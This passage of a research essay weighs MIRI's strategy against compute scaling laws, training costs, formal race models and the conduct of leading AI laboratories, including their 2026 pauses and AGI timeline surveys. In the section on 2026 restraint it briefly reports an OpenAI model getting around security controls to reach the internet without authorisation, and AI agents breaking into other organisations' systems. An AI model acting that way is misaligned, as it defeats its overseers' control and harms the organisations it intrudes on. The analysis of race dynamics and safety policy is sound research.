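Hanson's predictions about hardware were much closer to what happened. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom*, a retrospective that scores the two men's predictions, dates the deep learning boom from AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012. AlexNet ran on graphics chips, which let its makers train a far larger network than before in about a week. For the rest of the decade, the computing used in such projects doubled roughly every six months. The retrospective also favours Hanson on whether AI projects could share improvements. Yudkowsky had expected their designs to differ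 so much that an improvement to one would be hard to transfer to another. Most language models now use the same basic design, the transformer, so an improvement to it helps almost everyone.

Hanson admired Cyc, a project in which people entered facts about the world by hand as logical statements. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc understood almost nothing, and today's leading systems don't use it. Hanson was right that an AI would need an enormous amount of human knowledge, but wrong about how the AI would get it. Language models learn it from ordinary text, through a general training method that nobody has to adapt for each subject.

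Several readers disputed the conclusion about hardware. The transformer is a simple idea, and one reader asked whether modern chips or modern research papers would have helped more in 2008. This reader thought the papers would have, because researchers would have known what to do with the computers they had or could buy. Another pointed out that some language models now run on a laptop. But those models are much weaker than the largest ones, and training a model takes far more computing than running it.

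In 2008, Yudkowsky said it would count against him to some degree if programmers with only partial insight pushed an AI up to average human ability, perhaps using huge amounts of hardware, while the AI still couldn't redesign itself. He thought this was unlikely, but the development of language models has looked a lot like it. He also predicted that such an AI could not improve smoothly past the level of a very smart human without setting off an intelligence explosion. That prediction is still open.

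He has since attributed the heavy use of computing to the limits of today's researchers rather than to any basic fact about computer science. He may be right, but MIRI's plan depended on what people could discover in time, and so far they have found it easier to buy more chips than to find methods that need fewer.

### What extra computing buys

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how much a language model improves when its developers spend more on training. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers of many sizes to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They scored each model by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

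They found that, with enough data and a model of the best size for the budget, the loss L depends on training compute C as

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050.

Here C is in petaflop/s-days, and one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

The formula gives a loss of about 1.88 for 1,000 petaflop/s-days of computing. Ten times as much computing reduces the loss by 11 per cent, to about 1.68, and raises the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token from about 15 to 19 per cent. Each further tenfold increase cuts the loss by another 11 per cent, so halving the loss requires about a million times as much computing.

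These returns diminish steeply but are unusually predictable. Kaplan and colleagues found that the relation held as compute varied by a factor of about a hundred million, but noted that it must level off eventually. A company could therefore estimate the effect of a larger budget before spending it, without understanding how the network worked. It couldn't tell from the formula which new abilities would come with a lower loss, so it still had to bet that they would be useful.

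Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network mattered very little. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss, provided the total number of weights stayed the same. This is limited evidence against Yudkowsky's emphasis on architecture, because nearly all their networks were versions of the same design, and an undiscovered design might follow a much better curve.

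The formula assumes that developers divide their computing well between a larger model and more training text. Training compute is roughly

C = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens,

so a fixed budget forces a choice. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase on the size of the model. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this looks odd at first, because in their own results doubling the data reduces the loss slightly more than doubling the number of weights. Their reason was that a larger model learns more from each token and so needs fewer of them to reach a given loss.

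Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the results in three ways, one of which used the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text exactly. The other two terms are penalties for too small a model and too little training data. All three methods implied that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both about 3.2 times.

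"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributes the earlier result from Kaplan's team partly to the learning rate, or step size. Kaplan's team had lowered it on the same schedule regardless of training length, which made shorter runs look worse than they could have. Many of the earlier models were also very small.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an existing model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens for each weight instead of about one. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. However, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the result, cites later work in which better data lowered the best ratio of tokens to weights.

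Chinchilla shows that an insight can produce a large gain without a larger training run. But the team found that insight by training hundreds of models, which a group without a large computing budget could not have done.

### From two graphics cards to a billion times the computing

AlexNet trained on two consumer graphics cards, which a graduate student could buy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training it took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the formula above took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, but Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

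That is an increase of roughly a billion times in thirteen years, or about fivefold a year. It agrees with Epoch AI's 2024 finding that the training compute of leading models had grown four to five times a year since 2010. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are less certain than the one for GPT-3, because outsiders have to infer them from evidence such as the number of chips. But even a threefold error would make little difference to a trend this steep.

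Cheaper and faster chips account for only part of the growth in training compute. Developers also used many more chips and ran them for longer, so the largest training runs became expensive. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the cost of these runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a budget that pays for one leading training run would pay for about an eightieth of one five years later.

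### MIRI's budget and its rivals'

MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and between $6 million and $7.5 million the following year. In the summer of 2020 Lambda, which rents out computing, estimated that training GPT-3, then the most famous language model, would cost about $4.6 million at its prices. MIRI could have paid for one such run from its annual budget if it had spent far less on staff. By 2023 its budget was too small to train a leading model. Epoch AI estimated that the chips and energy for GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, more than five times what MIRI had expected to spend in 2020.

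The cost of the final training run also understates what a laboratory must spend to compete, because it leaves out failed attempts, smaller experiments and the engineers who run them. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, reported costs of about £780 million for 2020, or roughly $1 billion. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, enough to fund MIRI for about 135 years at its 2020 rate of spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, most of it on research and development. Only a minority of that research computing went to the final training runs of released models.

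OpenAI's founders had foreseen some of this. After Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company in 2024, it published some of the founders' correspondence in a post called *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. According to the post, the founders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of computing, and came to expect costs of billions of dollars a year. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and it raised less than $140 million in total as one.

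In early 2018, Musk forwarded his colleagues a message whose writer suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and might even be sufficient. The writer also doubted that OpenAI could ever compete with Google given how it raised money. Musk agreed. That December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

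OpenAI chose which emails to publish during a lawsuit, and Musk had a reason to stress the cost, since he wanted OpenAI to rely on his car company, Tesla. The emails are still useful evidence because of their dates. Before Kaplan's team published its formula and before GPT-3 existed, OpenAI's leaders had already decided that they needed enormous sums. In the same years, MIRI was looking for an alternative to the method OpenAI planned to spend the money on.

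Safety research also had far fewer people. In early 2023 perhaps 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, on a fairly generous count, while at least 100,000 probably worked on machine learning. The machine learning figure is a guess, based partly on the 30,000 people who attended one of the field's conferences in 2021. Most people in machine learning were not trying to build AGI, but even if only one in twenty did work that helped the leading laboratories, they would have outnumbered the safety researchers by more than sixteen to one. At OpenAI, about seven of roughly 400 employees were on the team working on aligning superhuman systems. Safety research had still grown a great deal since MIRI's estimate of fewer than five people in 2014.

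### Better algorithms and cheaper models

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has also fallen quickly. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues examined more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, a team that waited four years could match an old result with 1/64 of the compute.

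This supports Yudkowsky to some extent, because ideas have clearly been worth a lot. But Epoch AI's published figures suggest that training compute grew faster than algorithms improved, though one reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom* remembered them as showing the opposite. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year, while training compute grew four to five times a year. Ho and colleagues also concluded that extra computing had contributed more to progress than better algorithms.

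Many different researchers made most of these improvements and often published them, so the richest laboratories could use them too. A better algorithm helps a small team compete only if its rivals don't have it.

OpenAI's computing bill in 2024 was about 950 times MIRI's entire budget in 2020. By a rough calculation, to make up for that with more efficient algorithms alone, MIRI would have had to find, and keep secret, advances worth about six and a half years of the whole field's algorithmic progress. A single discovery could be that large, and Yudkowsky hoped for one in 2008, but no known discovery since 2012 resembles it.

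The best evidence that a small budget can produce a strong model comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in December 2024 used about $5.6 million worth of rented chip time. This was less than MIRI spent in 2020, yet the model did about as well as leading American models on many tests.

DeepSeek's figure left out its earlier research and experiments, and the company trained the model on a cluster of about 2,000 advanced chips. The model also came more than four years after GPT-3, when developers knew far more about which methods worked. Cheap models like this show that a well-organised follower can catch up for much less than the leader spent. The build-first strategy needed the careful team to be ahead, so this did not help it and if anything made it harder, because a laboratory that reached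 AGI first would have less time before others could copy it.

Small groups can save even more by starting from someone else's model. Hobbyists have often improved open models by training them on answers from GPT-4. But those savings exist only because a large company has already paid to train the stronger model.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, still thinks compute is not the main obstacle. In the discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he wrote that on his models superintelligence "doesn't require much compute, just ideas", and that people were already making progress on those ideas. He described the comment as about three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy.

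The human brain gives this view some support, since it learns from far less text than a language model and uses very little power. Scaling laws can't rule it out, because they describe only the methods people have tried. But Byrnes's view doesn't make MIRI's plan workable, because if superintelligence needs only ideas, any group that finds or copies them can build it, including a careless one. Byrnes expects that someone eventually will, and that people can only delay it.

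### Building an AI and contributing theory

These figures explain why MIRI could not have built a leading AI by the method that worked, but not why it failed to produce the theory. Logical induction took five people and no computing cluster, and more money would not have made the proof easier. An organisation with a few million dollars a year could still have supplied an idea for a richer laboratory to use, as Soares had hoped in 2018.

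Some alignment research needs large models. The experiments on game-playing agents were cheap, but studying emergent misalignment can require some of the largest open models. This work costs far less than building a leading model, provided someone else has trained one and gives access to it. A small group therefore depends on a company to share its models and then to adopt what the group discovers.

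Some of MIRI's researchers were already taking the second problem seriously. In 2020 Evan Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. According to MIRI's account of that year, he judged them on alignment and on how competitive they were in training and performance. A company has a reason not to use a safe method if it costs much more than an unsafe one.

If safety had added a tenth to the cost of computing, the proportion Yudkowsky allowed for extra programming in 2001, GPT-4's final training run would have cost about $4 million more. That is more than half of MIRI's 2020 budget, but it would have been a minor expense for OpenAI.

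## Race models and company conduct: why rivals did not wait

A safety measure that adds only a tenth to a company's costs can still make it lose to a competitor that skips the measure. Whether rich laboratories would wait for a theory of alignment, or use one that slowed them down, therefore depended on what each expected the others to do. Researchers have modelled this choice since at least 2013, and the founders of four well-known laboratories, several of whom feared advanced AI, have had to make it.

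### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much risk competing teams would take if the first powerful AI decided the outcome for everyone. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

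A team gets 1 point if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by cutting its precautions.

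If two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is, they choose the same safety level s and each has an even chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. A win is worth s, so the team gains εs. But the half of races it would have won anyway are now more dangerous, so it also loses ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at s = 1/2. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team can expect a quarter of a point, compared with half a point if both had taken full precautions.

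Now suppose both teams know both capabilities, 0.9 and 0.7. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.3, it scores 0.6. The weaker team can beat that by choosing a safety level just under 0.1, and it will, because losing is worth nothing to it. The stronger team therefore has to reduce its safety to 0.2, the size of its lead, and accept an 80 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The average gap between two random capabilities is 1/3, so the average risk is 2/3.

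If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes more risk than a strong one. With these numbers, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3, and the risk is again 2/3.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster in other cases:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows them all |
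|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and so does a greater role for skill. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With the importance of skill set at µ = 5 and enmity at e = 0.5, the risk is about 3 per cent with two teams and 1 per cent with five.

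Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race was safest when teams did not know how capable they or their rivals were. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Scaling laws have since reduced that ignorance.

The timing problem in MIRI's plan also appears in the model. A careful team can take only the precautions its lead allows, and MIRI expected the leading project to be very far ahead.

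The model makes several simplifying assumptions that matter here. All teams agree on how much risk a given level of precautions leaves, whereas real developers disagree strongly about this. Each team chooses its precautions only once, so it can't respond to its rivals, and it can't make a binding agreement with them. Safety work is assumed never to improve a product. The model also assumes that the first AI determines the outcome for everyone, and the build-first strategy depends on the same assumption.

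### What later models change

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Their model has two states, and if their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m is how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives the stronger side a 55 per cent chance of winning when m = 1 and an 88 per cent chance when m = 10.

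States that learn of a large gap compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. They also found that the race is more dangerous when the losing side's work can cause a disaster too. However, they describe an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding when to deploy a dangerous technology, the weaker side's behaviour also depends on hostility, and a moderately hostile state that is behind holds back unless it catches up with the leader.

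Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading AI is ahead of it. Suppose that racing would increase both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year and that safety can keep up with half that speed. Racing together is then more profitable than staying level with safety unless it brings a risk of disaster above about 10 per cent a year. This follows from their condition for pacing,

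hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (growth in profits from racing).

When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, only restraint is stable. In between, both outcomes are stable, so what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. Two selfish firms can therefore slow down without a government if they believe the danger is large and can see what the other is doing. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, where each team chooses only once, keeping capabilities private can make the race either safer or more dangerous than making them public, depending on the enmity between the teams and how much skill matters.

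Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories moving from AI that automates programming for machine learning to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. The laboratories race because each wants to win and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan estimates that the desire to win explains about 65 per cent of the difference in risk, or 44 per cent if racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75.

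These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted how strongly the laboratories respond to the prize so that they would race at the assumed speed. The comparisons between policies are more useful. If every laboratory had to devote a quarter of its computing to safety, five times the assumed share, the risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent. A laboratory that slows down alone also achieves much less than a rule for everyone would, because its rivals slow down less than it does.

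*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little evidence from people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Their unsafe choices seemed to come from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not only from a taste for risk. The main findings are exploratory, and a volunteer in a game has much less at stake than the head of a company.

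*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the premise that each side does better by racing, regardless of what the other does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and adds risks for the racer too, so it may not be in anyone's interest. If that is right, companies race partly because they have misjudged their position. Einstein said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

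### Four laboratories

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had been an early reader of LessWrong and had given talks warning about AGI. In an interview on the forum in 2011, he called AI his number one risk for the century. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and later worked at OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* that when he joined, Hassabis had almost all the executive power and Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. According to Ngo, Legg had recently set up two teams, one to make AGI safe and a secretive one to build it. Some of Ngo's friends there called the second the "danger team".

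Fear of Google, which owned DeepMind, helped to create OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly in 2001, when he rejected a ban as unworkable and concluded that the right people should hurry. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015.

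OpenAI began as a non-profit that expected to share its research. In Gan's model, complete and immediate sharing would slow a race down to the common pace, because no laboratory could get ahead. But OpenAI's leaders never planned to share everything indefinitely. Within a month of the founding, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they came closer to building AI.

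Dario Amodei, who had led the work on GPT-3, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues. They argued that safety researchers needed to work on the most capable models, and that a careful company near the front could raise standards elsewhere. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT but held Claude back. It later competed to build the most capable models. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for that early restraint but thinks Amodei's work at OpenAI did much to create the race that Anthropic says it must now take part in.

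Sutskever's company came closest to repeating the original plan. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to build only a safe superintelligence, so that it would not have to compete on products first. It aimed to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Like MIRI, it relied on a small, talented team shielded from commercial pressure, but it did not plan to finish a mathematical theory before building. By April 2025, investors valued it at about $32 billion.

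Sutskever became less certain of that plan. In a November 2025 interview, he said the company might release its AI gradually, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. Gradual release would reduce the isolation that was meant to keep the company out of the race.

All four foundings added a competitor, which usually raises the risk of disaster in the 2013 model. But the teams in that model differ only in capability, so it can't account for the founders' best argument. They could argue that a laboratory that cares more about avoiding disaster than its rivals might take more precautions with the same lead. This helps only if the laboratory stays near the front and is still willing to use up its lead on safety, so it matters what these companies promised to do when those two aims conflicted.

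### Promises to stop

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is a good answer to the race model, because two teams that merge are no longer racing each other.

However, the charter leaves OpenAI to decide whether a rival is safe enough and close enough. The clause also fits a race with one clear leader better than one in which several companies are months apart, because in a close race OpenAI would be near AGI too. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause. When the board approached Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, it was trying to resolve the leadership crisis that followed its dismissal of Altman, not applying the charter. Amodei declined, and Altman was back within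 days.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. This commitment did not depend on an assessment of its rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

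The new position closely resembles the formula in "Racing to the Precipice", where a team can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic made the original promise when it was smaller and the danger was further off. It dropped the promise when the models were much more capable, which made a pause more likely to be needed but also a greater sacrifice. This is the clearest evidence in the companies' conduct that competition weakened a safety commitment.

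Google DeepMind's safety framework also lets the company consider competitors' models when it decides whether a release is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own would add little extra danger. Each company can reason this way about the others while the total danger rises. Each of the three companies wrote its own threshold for stopping, though they could have agreed on a shared one.

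### When alignment research helps the race

In the race model, safety lowers a team's score. But alignment researchers developed much of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models more useful.

Ngo argues that this happened at three leading laboratories in turn. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed for larger language models, partly because he argued that researchers needed a model strong enough to discuss human values with. He later led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics chips. Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback there, told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

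OpenAI next trained a model called WebGPT to answer questions by searching the internet. The researcher John Schulman justified it partly as alignment work, because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. WebGPT led directly to ChatGPT, which one member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

The work then spread to competitors. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind knowing that OpenAI had already developed models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He urged his new colleagues to catch up, and in 2020 he and Jack Rae began Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. Hassabis had thought the method was too easy to work, but later said that a real chatbot needed it. Anthropic's first published paper described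 building a general assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly.

Christiano has defended the work on human feedback. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. He also argues that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate AI and invest less at first. They would then have rushed to invest once they saw their mistake, making progress faster and more abrupt when it was most dangerous. He would rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a cheaper one would leave developers room to scale up suddenly.

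Ngo answers the factual claim with OpenAI's own results. As he reads them, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on human feedback to those of a 175-billion-weight model that had learned from examples. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, replied that this probably overstates the benefit, because the smaller model had been trained to please those same raters. Google's experience partly supports Christiano. In 2022 its chatbot LaMDA, trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, was fluent enough to convince one of Google's engineers that it was conscious. Google did not release it widely until ChatGPT had succeeded, which suggests that OpenAI's decision to launch mattered at least as much as the technique.

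Christiano's argument about sudden progress is harder to test. It works only if there is some limit on progress that people can't quickly remove later. Otherwise, starting early just means getting further. Ngo points out that people who worried about AI found similar reasons to speed up investment, algorithms and public awareness, until hardly any limit remained except the supply of chips. Companies then began spending enormous sums on chips too.

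It is fairly clear that alignment researchers helped build the products that intensified the race. It is much less clear how many months or years they saved, because other people might have done the same work. Ngo's main complaint is that researchers, including himself, accepted weak arguments for work that also brought money and prestige. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad overall, and he withdrew an accusation that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back the paper on scaling laws.

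Some researchers did hold back. In the discussion under Ngo's history, a member of a research group in Prague recalled that in early 2023 the group had several ideas for making language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking. It published none of these ideas and returned to theory. The group got no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2026. MIRI had accepted similar disadvantages when it kept its research private. Groups that hold back in this way tend to stay small, so they have little influence over how fast others move.

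### Restraint in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

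OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI later said that it had also paused evaluations and that stopping had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, the Chinese business news service Yicai reported in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Because OpenAI was responding to a failure inside the company, this shows that it would stop for a while after losing control of a model, but not that it would stop as a precaution.

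At the end of September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It includes no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race because each laboratory still gains just as much by going faster, although audits could make development safer at a given speed.

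On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns most of its abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. He calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up half its lead.

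Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable models. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work and says it will extend the delay if security is not good enough by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). But smaller experiments are continuing and will recover some of the lost time.

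The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, so the company was not short of money. Its share price rose 16 per cent that day, although this may be partly due to good news from a broker and a stock index. UA.News also reports a commercial explanation from Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who says laboratories may find it easier to become profitable if they all slow down, because each new model costs much more than the last. Slowing down would then be less of a sacrifice and no less useful, but a company that does so alone still risks losing customers.

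Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay later the same day. They proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising the limit as companies proved that their safeguards worked. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. As a rough measure of intelligence, they suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Altman and Brockman did not say what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

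Amodei wants Congress to set the rules because he thinks only a law can make every company comply. His proposals include an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Another reason to involve the government is that a court might treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. The 2013 model left out these agreements for simplicity, but they may also be difficult in practice. President Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagrees that the industry needs to.

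The recent pauses are evidence against the claim that competing companies can never slow down. They also fit Fudenberg and Koh's result that restraint becomes easier to sustain as firms come to believe the danger is greater. But the pauses came after years of racing, when companies had seen their own AI agents break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic can also end its delay at any time. MIRI's mathematics needed years of further work, perhaps decades, while in 2026 even the most cautious leading company's delay was a matter of weeks.

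## Forecasts and measured trends: how much time was left

Whether MIRI could finish its mathematics in time depended on how soon someone else would build AGI, and Yudkowsky expected it early. In a September 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: Singularity?*, he expected other AI researchers to build it by 2020 if he was "not running things", and said he would like to have it done by 2005. Soon afterwards, "The Plan to Singularity" set a target of 2010, though Yudkowsky would have preferred 2005. He described the document as a way of changing the future, not a projection of it.

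In January 2002 a correspondent reminded Yudkowsky that a year earlier he had put the Singularity, his word for the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, between 2008 and 2025. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: When Singularity?* that he did not remember the prediction, but that his current range was 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, attributes nearly the same range to "Creating Friendly AI", with 2008 or 2010 as the most probable date. The site took the wording second-hand from a forum post, so the 2002 message is better evidence.

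In 2002, the dates Yudkowsky considered most likely were six to thirteen years away. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers, and their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. By these estimates, MIRI had about as much time left when it turned to policy as it had near its beginning.

But the early dates meant different things in 1999 and 2023. In 1999 Yudkowsky hoped to reach the goal fifteen years before anyone else, so his earliest date was for his own success. By 2023 MIRI was no longer trying to build an AI, and an early date meant less time to prepare for somebody else's. The timing condition for the build-first strategy depends on the time until a rival succeeds, which Yudkowsky estimated at about twenty years in 1999 and MIRI's researchers estimated at nine in 2023.

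MIRI's estimates seem to have lengthened in between, although the evidence is thin. In 2013 its director was discussing AI that might be decades away, and in 2018 Soares wrote that his colleagues disagreed about timelines. In 2021 he gave a figure of around 85 per cent by 2070, but no median. If the chance were the same every year, that figure would imply even odds by about 2039, eighteen years later. In January 2024 MIRI wrote that AGI might well be only a few years away and that it "no longer" seemed likely to be more than thirty years away, which suggests that some people there had once thought it was.

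The 2023 poll used the definition of AGI from a question on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers. The mean answer was 14.6 years, well above the median, partly because one researcher said 52.

### What other forecasters expected

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that asks machine learning researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will have a 50 per cent chance of existing. It defines this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of four rounds:

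| Year of survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected time left fell by 27 years between the first survey and the last. Eight of those years had passed between the surveys, and the other nineteen came from researchers moving their expected date earlier. In 2022 that date was only two years earlier than in 2016. In the next survey it was another twelve years earlier, and ChatGPT had come out between the two. MIRI had given up on its main research programme in December 2020, so most of this change came too late to explain that decision.

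For its latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis used 1,580 of the replies. The group thinks the sample probably has too few people from frontier laboratories, which now publish less at those venues. The answers were also 21 months old when they appeared in September 2026.

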